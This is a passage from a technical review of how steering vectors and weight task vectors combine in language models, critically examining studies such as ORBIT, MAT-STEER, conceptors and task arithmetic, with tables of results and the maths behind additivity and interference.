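The two vectors' average score was usually lower than that of a prompt asking for a brief answer in the target language. Results varied widely between languages. Llama 3.1 8B did worst, and Qwen2.5 14B did best, scoring high in most languages.

These scores may even be too high, because the researchers averaged each measure over all the answers before combining the averages. Suppose all the answers are relevant, but half are in German at full length and half are in English and 90% shorter. Then $L = 0.5$, $C = 0.45$ and $R = 1$, which gives a score of 57% although no answer is both German and short. The same problem arose with "chat" and "CAT", and scoring each answer on both attributes at once would solve it.

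However, the length measure counts tokens, and many languages need more tokens than English to express the same thing. If the comparison is with the model's ordinary English answer, a shorter answer in such a language could fail to count as short. This would affect the prompted answers too.

One of the paper's examples of success shows how much a short answer can leave out. When Llama 3.1 8B was steered with both vectors and asked how vaccinations protect people and what herd immunity is, it replied in ungrammatical German that vaccines protect against infection, illness and pain. It did not address herd immunity.

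Combining language with a vector that affects how often a model refuses requests worked better than combining it with conciseness.

### Do perpendicular vectors combine?

Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine well when they are nearly perpendicular. The language and conciseness vectors were nearly perpendicular at most depths but overlapped slightly in the late layers, which the researchers think could explain why the pair was less reliable.

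Three attributes give only three pairs of vectors, too few to establish a general rule. Kang and colleagues also compared languages and found that combining vectors tended to do the most harm where their similarity was furthest from zero. They call this preliminary support and say the relationship isn't perfect.

The late-layer overlap is also an odd explanation for the low scores. The researchers injected both vectors in the first half of the network, at layers 6 and 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, so they never added the vectors that overlap. The overlap was also positive, which by the geometry above should make each vector support the other. A simpler explanation is that a high token count could produce both the overlap and the low scores, without one causing the other. The overlap was larger for languages that split into more tokens, and the length measure is likely to penalise those languages.

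Ghasemi and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the claim. Their 13 personality-trait vectors mostly had small cosine similarities, so the claim predicts that plain sums of them should work. In Qwen2.5 7B, adding a single trait vector raised the average trait score from 1.29 to 2.89 on a 10-point scale. Adding two vectors, for pairs drawn from five of the traits, raised it only from 1.66 to 1.69. Some of those pairs may overlap more than is typical, but small cosine similarities weren't enough to make the sums work.

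A strongly negative similarity is more informative because it suggests the two attributes conflict. The conflict may come from how researchers define an attribute. Ghasemi and colleagues' prompts for the expert tone ask for technical vocabulary and citations of research, while their prompts for the concise tone ask for as few words as possible. Experts can be brief, but this "expert" vector probably includes length as well as expertise. A vector from prompts that hold length constant might conflict less with conciseness.

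Measuring the angle at only one layer can also mislead. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the vectors for two tones could be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

### Giving every vector the same length

The most obvious correction for unequal lengths is to make the vectors equally long before combining them. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* tests this on writing styles, such as a formal tone, rhetorical questions or the style of a children's book. The researchers extracted 36 style vectors in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and tuned the layer and strength of each. When each vector was used alone, traits that affect the whole response, such as a formal tone or a step-by-step structure, worked best, while rhyme and the style of a screenplay were among the worst.

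They then combined pairs in several ways. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for how strongly it showed each trait. The table gives the average expression of the two traits, which was about 76 in Qwen and 72 in Llama with single vectors.

| Method | Qwen: traits | Qwen: coherence | Llama: traits | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
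| Second vector made perpendicular to first | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Average of tuned vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Average of equal-length vectors, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Average of equal-length vectors, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Trait expression fell by at least 15 points with every method, a loss of between 22% and 52% of the single-vector score. Only the equal-length vectors kept coherence above 75, the level the researchers required when they tuned single vectors.

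Equal lengths didn't produce equal effects, though. At layer 20, one trait scored about 13 points higher than the other on average in both models. With different layers, the gap was only 3 to 5 points. Some traits probably need a stronger push than others, which equal lengths don't allow for. Tuning each vector individually does, but it doesn't guarantee balance, since the average of tuned vectors left a gap of 19 points in Llama.

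The equal-length method may be coherent partly because it steers less strongly. The researchers multiplied the average of the $k$ unit vectors by a strength $\alpha$, which they set to twice the average length of the original vectors at that layer. Each unit vector is therefore scaled by $\alpha/k$. With two traits, this equals the average length of the original vectors, whereas the individual tuning considered strengths of up to about five times a vector's own length.

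With four traits, each gets only half a typical length. If the vectors are perpendicular, the total length of the intervention shrinks from about 1.41 typical lengths with two traits to 1 with four. This would explain why coherence rose with this method as the researchers added more traits, while the traits faded. $\alpha$ has to grow in proportion to $k$ to keep each trait's push constant, or in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$ to keep the total length constant.

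With most methods, combining four traits had no effect or made them less visible than in neutral text. However, the test used summaries and emails, where many single vectors already worked less well than on the short questions they came from. The failure with four traits is therefore partly because single vectors transfer poorly to new kinds of writing.

The table has no row for the plain sum. The closest method it includes makes the second vector perpendicular to the first before adding them. Averaging equal-length vectors beat this method on traits in Qwen but not in Llama.

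### One layer or several

Kang and colleagues argue that plain sums have a poor reputation because researchers injected the vectors at the wrong layers. They describe two earlier results that fit this view. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) summed several vectors for broad behaviours and injected the total at one layer, which was largely unsuccessful. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) injected each vector at a different layer, and a model followed two instructions about its output at once, though this was a side experiment with one model and a few prompts. Kang and colleagues also mention Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who partly succeeded in combining two behaviours at a single layer, using trained vectors.

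These studies differ in their models, attributes and vectors, so the choice of layer may not explain the different outcomes. A direct test would compare adding the same two vectors at one layer with adding them at two separate layers. Kang and colleagues tested only separate layers, so their results don't show that separating the vectors helped.

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* comes closer to testing the two methods directly, and finds neither clearly better. Adding the vectors at different layers gave slightly better results in Qwen than making them perpendicular at a shared layer, but worse coherence in Llama. The comparison is weak because the two methods are identical for any pair whose vectors worked best at different layers. When both vectors worked best at the same layer, the researchers moved one down by a single layer. The only other possible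 gap between the vectors was four layers, compared with 8 to 20 in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

Using separate layers also creates a problem, because the layers in between transform the first vector, $v_1$. If $v_1$ is small, it becomes approximately $J v_1$, where $J$ is again the matrix of derivatives of those layers. The relevant angle at the later layer is therefore between $J v_1$ and the second vector, $v_2$. Kang and colleagues compared vectors extracted at the same layer, which could be perpendicular even if $J v_1$ and $v_2$ are not.

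The second vector also comes from activations to which the first had not been added. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, argue that this mismatch is why combined vectors fail. They use the "Big Five" personality traits from psychology, which include extraversion and neuroticism. Each vector is the weight vector of a simple classifier that separates texts high in a trait from texts low in it.

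They correct this by training the vectors in order. After training the first, they add it to the model at random strengths and record the activations at the layer where the second will go. They train the second vector on a mixture of these shifted activations and ordinary ones, so it has to separate high from low in both. They then train the third on activations shifted by the first two, and so on.

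They tested this on Llama 3 8B by trying to raise its extraversion and neuroticism and lower its agreeableness. The model described itself in response to a standard questionnaire, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a large increase usually means the output is becoming incoherent.

| Vectors | Perplexity | Extraversion (raise) | Neuroticism (raise) | Agreeableness (lower) |
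|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.95 | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| Trained separately | 27.16 | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 |
| Trained in order | 14.54 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 |
| Trained in order, random layers | 14.79 | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 |

The vectors trained separately barely changed the personality scores and nearly tripled the perplexity. They were already at separate layers, so using separate layers isn't enough on its own. The choice of layer still matters, because the vectors trained in order had almost no effect at random layers (last row). Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right, at least for this model and this set of traits.

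Training in order also made the vectors more nearly perpendicular. The separately trained ones overlapped considerably, especially for extraversion and openness. We can't tell from this experiment whether the improvement came from the new angles or from adapting to shifted activations. Hoppe and colleagues could have checked by using projection to make the separately trained vectors perpendicular, then testing those. They also didn't compare against a plain sum at one layer.

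### Gates that choose which tokens to change

A constant vector pushes every token equally, even tokens where the model already shows the attribute. With several vectors, these unnecessary pushes add up. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, address this with MAT-STEER, which gives each attribute $t$ a gate that depends on the activation $a$ at the current token:

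$$a' = a + \sum_t G_t(a)\, v_t, \qquad G_t(a) = \sigma(w_t \cdot a + b_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so a gate can leave a token almost unchanged or apply nearly the whole vector. For example, in the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the gate for reducing bias should open at "harmed" and stay closed at "the". The method then rescales the activation to its original length.

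The researchers train the vectors and gates together on examples with and without each attribute. Penalties keep the gates closed on tokens that already have the attribute, limit how many gates open at once, and push the vectors towards right angles to one another.

In Llama 3.1 8B, MAT-STEER raised accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on a test of truthfulness, from 48.1% to 57.6% on one of toxicity, and from 51.8% to 60.3% on one of bias. It beat the best other steering method by 2 to 4 points on each test. The paper doesn't present any of the other methods as a plain sum of separate vectors, so these gains don't show how much the gates help.

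Ghasemi and colleagues compared MAT-STEER with a plain sum, and MAT-STEER scored lower. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards pairs of personality traits and scored the answers from 0 to 10. The average was 1.42 with no steering, 2.04 with the plain sum and 1.51 with MAT-STEER. MAT-STEER's answers were more coherent (97.8 out of 100, against 92.1 for the plain sum), but that is easy to achieve when a method hardly changes the output. In another test, they steered Llama 3 8B towards helpful, coherent and short answers, and MAT-STEER made the answers slightly longer. Ghasemi and colleagues were testing an alternative to their own method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

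### Rotating the state instead of adding to it

ORBIT, Ghasemi and colleagues' method, tries to avoid both unequal lengths and growing sums by rotating the model's state. It first builds a small space from two directions per attribute, the steering vector and the main direction in which the individual pairs of examples vary around it. It then splits the state into a part inside this space, $h_{\text{in}}$, and a part outside it, $h_\perp$.

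For each attribute, a gate measures how far the state points away from the steering vector:

$$g_k = \max(0,\, -h \cdot \hat v_k)$$

An attribute that the state already points towards gets a gate of zero. The gates determine a target direction,

$$t = \frac{\sum_k g_k \hat v_k}{\left\|\sum_k g_k \hat v_k\right\|}$$

and the method turns the inside part to face it, without changing its length:

$$h' = h_\perp + \|h_{\text{in}}\|\, t$$

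If all the gates are zero, the state doesn't change. An optional "boost" then adds another push towards each attribute that the state points away from.

The table compares ORBIT, including the boost, with the plain sum. Scores are averages over Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each combination of attributes, the researchers chose the strongest plain sum that kept the text coherent.

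| Attributes | No steering | Plain sum | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tone | 3.92 | 6.14 | 6.43 |
| Two tones | 5.04 | 5.80 | 6.16 |
| Three tones | 5.20 | 5.62 | 5.68 |
| One personality trait | 1.37 | 2.59 | 3.46 |
| Two personality traits | 1.70 | 2.15 | 3.61 |
| Three personality traits | 1.86 | 2.13 | 3.59 |

The plain sum raises the score by 2.2 points for one tone, 0.8 for two and 0.4 for three. The gain falls faster than it would from averaging perpendicular vectors, if scores rose in proportion to steering strength. But the rows are only roughly comparable. Scores without steering rise from 3.92 with one tone to 5.04 with two, though they should be about the same because each tone appears equally often in both tests. The judge may score answers differently when it has to rate several tones at once.

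ORBIT's advantage over the plain sum is large for personality traits (about 1.5 points for pairs) and small for tones (about 0.4). With three tones, the plain sum scored slightly higher than ORBIT in two of the three models. ORBIT also seems better at avoiding gains in one attribute at the expense of another, which average scores can hide, but the paper's figures for this are inconsistent. For pairs of traits in Llama 3.2 3B, the share of targeted attributes that improved with ORBIT is 57% in the text and 81% in the table.

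Rotation probably isn't the main reason ORBIT works on personality traits. The researchers varied the boost for pairs of traits in Qwen2.5 7B. The score was 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with the boost at normal strength. The unchanged model scored 2.13 in the same test, so most of the gain came from the boost, a form of gated addition. ORBIT also acts at every layer, while the plain sum acts at only one, and Ghasemi and colleagues think this is why ORBIT can change traits that the sum barely affects.

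The method has little effect on conciseness and expertise, the pair of tones that conflict most. In Llama 3.2 3B, it raised conciseness from 5.75 to 6.38 and expertise from 7.50 to 7.69. The effect was much larger when the goal was a more casual and less expert tone. Casualness rose from 1.50 to 8.19, and expertise fell from 7.31 to 1.41. A casual answer usually sounds less expert, so the casual vector might have produced most of this change alone.

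### Conceptors and trained tokens

A single vector may also be too simple to describe an attribute. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) use conceptors, the soft projection matrices that Postmus and Abreu used for word tasks, to steer sentiment, political leaning and depression in Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Qwen2.5 3B. With conceptors, 13% of outputs were degenerate, against 58% with added vectors. These figures are for steering one concept at a time, so they don't show whether conceptors improve on adding two concept vectors together.

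AND combines two conceptors by keeping the directions they share, so its usefulness depends on how much the concepts overlap. The researchers measured overlap by taking the ten main directions of each concept's activations and averaging the squared cosines of the angles between the two sets, so that 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The overlap was about 0.19 for sentiment and political leaning, and about 0.34 for sentiment and depression. The researchers conclude that distant concepts share too little for AND to be useful, and recommend it for related ones, such as opinions on abortion and on LGBTQ rights, whose overlap was about 0.50.

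Some of the measured overlap may come from the offset that all activations share, rather than from the concepts, because this calculation doesn't subtract that offset. If the offset is one of the ten main directions for both concepts, it alone contributes 0.1, about half of the overlap between sentiment and politics.

Kang and colleagues see low overlap as a good sign for adding vectors, but it leaves AND with almost nothing to keep. Language and length are probably too unrelated for AND to help. NOT works better in such cases because removing one concept leaves most of the other intact. Removing sentiment preserved at least 80% of the structure for politics and depression.

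Pooling examples from both ends of a scale, such as positive and negative sentiment, also makes these conceptors unsuitable for some attributes. Each conceptor captures the whole scale, including at least 95% of the usual steering vector in the Gemma models, but it treats the two ends alike. It therefore can't by itself specify which end the researcher wants, as a request for a short answer requires.

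Trained steering tokens are an alternative to adding vectors to the activations. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) train artificial input tokens, including some for combining attributes. Kang and colleagues describe the training as self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Like a written instruction, the tokens stay available throughout the response, which could avoid the problem Xu had with a single position. But according to Ghasemi and colleagues, each new combination of attributes needs more training, so they left the tokens out of their experiments. Kang and colleagues didn't test them either, so neither study shows how much the tokens improve on a plain sum.

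## Adding weight changes instead of activations

The older kind of task vector changes a model's weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2023). To make one, researchers fine-tune a copy of a model on a task, then subtract the weights it started with:

$$\tau_A = \theta_A - \theta_0$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the base model's weights and $\theta_A$ for the weights after fine-tuning on task $A$. To combine two tasks, researchers add both weight task vectors to the base model, with strengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

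$$\theta = \theta_0 + \alpha\tau_A + \beta\tau_B$$

Ilharco and colleagues found that adding task vectors together could improve a single model on several tasks, and that subtracting a task vector made the model worse at that vector's task.

When researchers add a vector to activations, they choose the prompt and the position. A weight change has no such limits, because the model uses the same weights for every token of every input. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, and the two tasks change that matrix by $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$. Then

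$$(W + \Delta_A + \Delta_B)\,x = Wx + \Delta_A x + \Delta_B x$$

The layer's output gains two extra vectors, $\Delta_A x$ and $\Delta_B x$, as in activation steering, except that these vectors depend on the input $x$. Within this layer, the effects add exactly. The tasks begin to interact in the next layer, where task $B$'s change multiplies an input that task $A$ has already altered. If the next layer's weights change by $\Delta'_A$ and $\Delta'_B$, its output includes the term $\Delta'_B \Delta_A x$, which neither task produces alone.

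### Why small changes add

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be one output of the model, such as the logit of a particular token, and let $g(x)$ be its gradient at the base weights, which gives the output's sensitivity to each weight. If the weight changes are small,

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \alpha\, g(x)\cdot\tau_A + \beta\, g(x)\cdot\tau_B$$

Each vector contributes its own term, so the effects add. If $x$ is an input for task $A$ and $g(x)\cdot\tau_B = 0$, then $\tau_B$ doesn't disturb task $A$ on that input.

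This condition is stricter than requiring the two vectors to be perpendicular. Fine-tuning is a series of gradient steps, so $\tau_A$ is roughly a weighted sum of gradients on task $A$'s inputs. Suppose task $A$ has only two inputs, with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ of equal length, and $\tau_A = g_1 + g_2$. The vector $\tau_B = g_1 - g_2$ is perpendicular to $\tau_A$, but unless $g_1$ and $g_2$ are identical, adding it raises the output on task $A$'s first input and lowers it on the second.

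For larger changes, the approximation needs second-order terms. With $H$ as the matrix of second derivatives, these are

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, \tau_A^T H \tau_A + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2\, \tau_B^T H \tau_B + \alpha\beta\, \tau_A^T H \tau_B$$

Each of the first two terms is present when its vector acts alone, and the third is the interaction between the two vectors. Halving both strengths halves the first-order effects but cuts the interaction to a quarter. The effects of weaker vectors therefore add more exactly, but they are also smaller. The same expansion applies to two vectors added to the residual stream, with the activations in place of the weights.

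### Weight disentanglement

Researchers who merge models in this way usually want something different from a composite task. They want one model that reads traffic signs when it sees a traffic sign and digits when it sees a digit. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, named the property this requires weight disentanglement. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) writes it as a rule with separate cases for different inputs. For two tasks with separate sets of inputs $D_A$ and $D_B$, the rule is

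$$f(x;\theta_0 + \alpha\tau_A + \beta\tau_B) = \begin{cases} f(x;\theta_0 + \alpha\tau_A) & x \in D_A \\ f(x;\theta_0 + \beta\tau_B) & x \in D_B \\ f(x;\theta_0) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In a perfectly disentangled model, at most one of the two vectors affects any given input, so combining a French vector with a capitals vector could never turn "cat" into "CHAT". Disentanglement implies additivity, because $\tau_B$ has no effect on task $A$'s inputs and so adds nothing to the effect of $\tau_A$ there. But additivity also allows both vectors to change the same output, which a composite task needs. A successful merge of separate tasks is therefore weak evidence that two weight vectors can together perform one composite task.

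Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the idea on CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text. They fine-tuned it on eight image classification tasks, added all eight vectors at one shared strength, and averaged the merged model's accuracy over the tasks. They also applied the same vectors to a linearised model, which keeps only the first-order terms. If those terms explained why the sum works, the linearised model should do about as well.

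| CLIP version | Base model | Sum of eight vectors | Same sum, linearised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.4% | 71.4% | 57.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2% | 75.5% | 65.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.4% | 85.1% | 75.2% |

The linearised models did much worse, so the first-order derivation can't be the full explanation. But they lost a smaller share of their single-task accuracy when the vectors were added (18% against 24% in the smallest model), as one would expect if the terms that help with each task also cause interaction. Fine-tuning the linearised model from the start recovered most of its single-task accuracy and raised the score with the vectors added to 76.5% in the smallest model and 88.5% in the largest.

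Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also measured how often the merged model's prediction differed from that of the model with only the relevant vector added. The two models rarely disagreed near the base weights, but they disagreed more often once both strengths exceeded one. That fits an interaction proportional to $\alpha\beta$, although the measure only counts changed predictions.

Disentanglement seems to come from pretraining. When the researchers fine-tuned randomly initialised copies of the smallest model, the copies averaged 48.5% on their own tasks, but the sum of their vectors scored 5.5%, about the same as an untrained model. A proof in the supplement to *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* suggests that pretraining might help by providing different internal features for different tasks. It shows that, to first order, disentanglement holds if the tasks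 depend on different features. Fine-tuning on one task then leaves the weights for the other task's features almost unchanged. The proof doesn't show how often real tasks meet this condition.

### Related, unrelated and contradictory tasks

*Efficient Model Editing with Task Vector Bases* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that the convenient assumption of separate inputs doesn't hold in the standard image benchmarks. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies how the relationship between two tasks affects the sum of their task vectors. Its theory covers a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and yes-or-no tasks that each depend on a single pattern in the input.

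A simplified version of the argument shows why the relationship matters. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity between the two patterns, and add the first vector at strength 1 and the second at strength $\lambda$. The model's response is then about $1 + \lambda c$ to the first pattern and $c + \lambda$ to the second. If each task needs a response of at least 1, then

$$\lambda c \ge 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda \ge 1 - c$$

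The second vector must be added at full strength if the tasks are unrelated ($c = 0$), but less is enough if they are related ($c > 0$), because the first vector already contributes to the second task. If the tasks are contradictory ($c < 0$), no strength works for both, because the first condition requires $\lambda$ to be zero or negative and the second requires it to be greater than 1.

Li and colleagues checked this with a small image model that classified coloured digits as odd or even. In the first task's images, most odd digits were one colour and most even digits were the other. The second task's images had the same pattern (related), the opposite pattern (contradictory) or no pattern (unrelated). The table gives accuracy at the best $\lambda$ between −1 and 2, with the change from the separately fine-tuned models in brackets.

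| Tasks | Best $\lambda$ | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1.4 | 91.8% (−3.1) | 88.4% (−5.7) |
| Related | 0.2 | 95.6% (0.0) | 92.5% (−3.2) |
| Contradictory | 0.6 | 79.5% (−16.7) | 62.5% (−33.7) |

The contradictory pair doesn't fit well with the rule that tasks conflict when no output satisfies both. Both tasks are to decide whether a digit is odd, and every image has one correct answer. The conflict comes from colour, which each fine-tuned model could use as a shortcut. Subtracting the second vector reduced accuracy on its task to 5%, far below chance, which suggests that the model was answering by colour. So whether two vectors conflict depends on both the tasks and what the model learned from the examples. Activation vectors could have the same problem, since they can also carry the format and language of their examples.

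Related tasks tend to produce similar weight changes. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) compares descriptors of the weight changes from different tasks. The descriptors' cosine similarity was 0.57 for two satellite-image tasks and 0.32–0.44 among three digit-like tasks, but −0.15 between recognising cars and recognising scenes.

How much does similarity matter when vectors are added? Zeng and colleagues derive a limit on the damage that doesn't assume separate inputs or a particular architecture. If the strengths are positive and add up to one, the loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ on task $i$ rises above that of its own fine-tuned model by at most

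$$\mathcal{L}_i(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i) \le K_i\, C\,(1 + \epsilon)$$

The vectors' squared length is at most $C$, the size of their cosine similarity is at most $\epsilon$, and $K_i$ describes how sharply the loss curves near $\theta_i$. Zeng and colleagues take the bound as a reason to prefer nearly perpendicular vectors. But $\epsilon$ can't exceed 1, so going from perpendicular to identical directions only doubles the bound, while doubling the vectors' length quadruples it. The strengths add up to one, so the result covers weighted averages, not plain sums.

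### Measuring interaction over a grid of strengths

The evidence so far comes mostly from image classifiers. Zhu and colleagues measured additivity in language models, using the additive prediction for output probabilities. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. They used 3,000 examples per task and LoRA, which trains a small low-rank change to each weight matrix. The first four tasks were maths, coding, following general instructions and responding safely to users, and they trained on each task three times with different random seeds.

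For each pair of vectors, the researchers tried every combination of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2, giving a grid of 49 models. The models on the edges of the grid, where one strength is zero, show what each vector does alone at each strength. The other 36 models contain both vectors. For each of these, the researchers combined the matching edge results into an additive prediction $p_{\text{add}}$ for the next token and compared it with the actual probabilities $p_{\alpha,\beta}$. Because the prediction uses each vector's measured effect at the same strength, it doesn't count as interaction when a vector's own effect isn't proportional to its strength.

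The result is an interaction ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{average of } \mathrm{JSD}(p_{\alpha,\beta},\, p_{\text{add}})}{\text{average of } \mathrm{JSD}(p_{\alpha,\beta},\, p_0)}$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. The numerator measures the departure from additivity, and the denominator measures how far the two vectors together moved the model from its base probabilities $p_0$. Both averages cover the 36 models and 60 prompts of one kind. Before computing them, the researchers rescaled every weight vector to the median length.

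On code prompts in Qwen2.5 1.5B, the ratio was 2.5% for code plus maths and 8.5% for code plus safety. The table shows how many percentage points higher the ratio was for code plus safety.

| Prompts | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 6.2 | 6.0 | 9.5 | 4.9 |
| Instructions | 5.3 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 5.3 |
| Safety | 5.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 | not tested |
| Maths | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | not tested |

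The differences on code and instruction prompts appeared for every seed in all four models. They were smaller (4.4 and 3.0 points) but still present when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of the smallest model instead of using LoRA. Whether two vectors interact therefore depends on the prompt as well as the tasks.

The near-zero difference on maths prompts depends on dividing by how far the model moved from its base probabilities, though. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the average departure from additivity on these prompts was about 2.4 times as large for code plus safety as for code plus maths, but code plus safety also moved the model 2.3 times as far, so the ratios were nearly equal. On code prompts, the departure was 4.7 times as large and the movement only 1.4 times as large.

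A high ratio doesn't always mean that tasks conflict, either. Zhu and colleagues added two vectors for the same task, trained with different seeds, and expected a ratio near zero. They got 9.3% on code prompts, the least additive result among their comparisons there. The second vector may push the model further in a direction where the first already had most of its effect. A random vector of the same length gave a ratio of at most 0.5%.

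### Predicting pairs in advance

Before training vectors for summarisation and English-to-French translation, Zhu and colleagues predicted that each would interact strongly with safety and with instructions, moderately with code and weakly with maths. Averaged over six kinds of prompt, each of the four "strong" pairs interacted more than either of the two "weak" ones, as predicted in all eight comparisons.

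This is encouraging, but the eight predictions aren't independent because the pairs share vectors. The researchers checked how often swapping the labels of the four original tasks would do as well. Of the 12 distinct ways to assign the labels, only the real one gave eight correct predictions, so $p = 1/12 \approx 0.083$, the lowest value possible with this design. Some of the margins were small, such as 9.4% for safety plus summarisation against 8.5% for maths plus summarisation.

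The predictions were less reliable for finer comparisons and for code and maths prompts. The "strong" pairs beat the "moderate" ones in only five of eight comparisons. The predictions for strong against weak pairs were all correct on instruction, safety and summarisation prompts, but only half were correct on code prompts and three of eight on maths prompts.

### How a prompt template changes the result

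The format of the prompt can also greatly change how much the same two merged models differ. On 60 public code prompts, code plus safety had a ratio 6.9 points higher than code plus maths. When the researchers put the same prompts into the instruction template they had used for fine-tuning, the difference fell to 0.3 points. With a chat template that the vectors had never been trained on, the difference was 12.5 points, although the researchers had predicted that it would fall there too.

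In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, a follow-up by the lead author alone, Zhu (2026) attributes this mostly to the denominator, the size of the change in output. The vectors changed the output about 13 times as much with the training template as without it (an average divergence of 0.32 versus 0.025), while the absolute departure from additivity did not shrink. For example, a departure of 0.002 is 8% of 0.025 but only 0.6% of 0.32.

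Zhu and colleagues describe the template as hiding interference. For someone who only uses the merged model with that template, though, a small departure from a large and useful effect may not matter. The interference does matter if others use the model with different prompts. The template also doesn't keep the ratio low in larger merges, where it rose from 0.3% with two vectors to 82% with six.

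These ratios are all for the first token of the answer. Over whole reference answers, the difference between the pairs was 3.7 points on the public code prompts, and on maths it was 1.9 points instead of nearly zero. When the researchers ran the code that the models wrote, they couldn't tell whether the pairs differed. The estimated difference was 4.1 points on one benchmark, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to 12.6, and close to zero on another.

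### Does interaction make a merge fail?

Zhu's follow-up tests this directly with the interaction term that Xu used for personas. It computes the term from four models (the base model, two models with one vector each, and the merged model) instead of four prompts. Subtracting the term from the merged model's residual stream leaves the base model's state plus the separate effects of the two vectors. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, subtracting it at layer 3 or 8 had almost no lasting effect, because later layers rebuilt the term to at least 99% of its original size. Subtracting it at layer 25 removed 56% of the measured departure from additivity for code plus safety, but slightly increased the departure for code plus maths.

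Removing the interaction term didn't repair failed merges. Where coding performance had collapsed, subtracting the whole term near the output left the score unchanged. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it recovered at most 4% of the loss. The smaller model still failed even when Zhu removed the term at every position throughout generation. The damage therefore came from the changes each vector makes alone, which added up to a state the model couldn't use. A sum of activation vectors could fail in the same way.

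Zhu tested few models, all fine-tuned with LoRA, and the main cases of collapse come from artificial settings. More generally, rounding errors can overwhelm the interaction term because it is a small difference between four nearly equal states. At the 16-bit precision normally used for training, rounding produced 75–90% of the interaction that each layer seemed to create.

### Overlap between singular vectors

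Cosine similarity treats all of a model's weights as one long list, which ignores the layers they belong to. Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2024), in *Task Singular Vectors*, look at each layer's change separately. Any matrix $\Delta$ can be written as a sum of simple parts:

$$\Delta = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^T, \qquad \Delta x = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (v_k \cdot x)\, u_k$$

The $v_k$ are called right singular vectors and the $u_k$ left singular vectors. Each part adds the output direction $u_k$ in proportion to how far the input points along $v_k$. A weight change therefore works like several steering vectors whose strengths depend on the input. A few parts are often enough to keep most of the accuracy. In a CLIP model, keeping 3% of the parts for each task reduced average accuracy over 20 tasks by 1.5 points.

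Suppose each of two tasks changes a layer by a single part, and the input points exactly along $v_A$. With both changes, the layer's output gains

$$\sigma_A u_A + \sigma_B\,(v_B \cdot v_A)\, u_B$$

If $v_A$ and $v_B$ are perpendicular, task $B$'s weight change doesn't affect how the layer processes this input. The more they overlap, the more that change affects task $A$'s computation. This makes the first-order condition for non-interference concrete within one layer.

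Gargiulo and colleagues turn overlap into an interference score. They collect the left singular vectors of all the tasks in a matrix $U$, the right ones in $V$ and the sizes $\sigma$ in $\Sigma$:

$$\mathrm{STI} = \left\|(U^T U - I)\,\Sigma\,(V^T V - I)\right\|_1$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. With one part per task, the score is proportional to $(u_A \cdot u_B)(v_A \cdot v_B)$, so it is zero if either pair of vectors is perpendicular. This is too lenient because, if $v_A$ and $v_B$ are identical and $u_A$ and $u_B$ are perpendicular, the score is zero even though every input that triggers one change triggers the other just as strongly. Whether this does harm depends on what later layers do with $u_B$.

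One merging method keeps the largest singular components of each task's weight change, then replaces the combined singular vectors with the closest set of mutually perpendicular vectors. In the smallest CLIP model, this raised average accuracy over ordinary task arithmetic from 70.8% to 85.9% with eight tasks, and from 60.5% to 77.1% with 20. Because the method also discards most of each weight change, these results alone don't show how much of the gain comes from reducing overlap.

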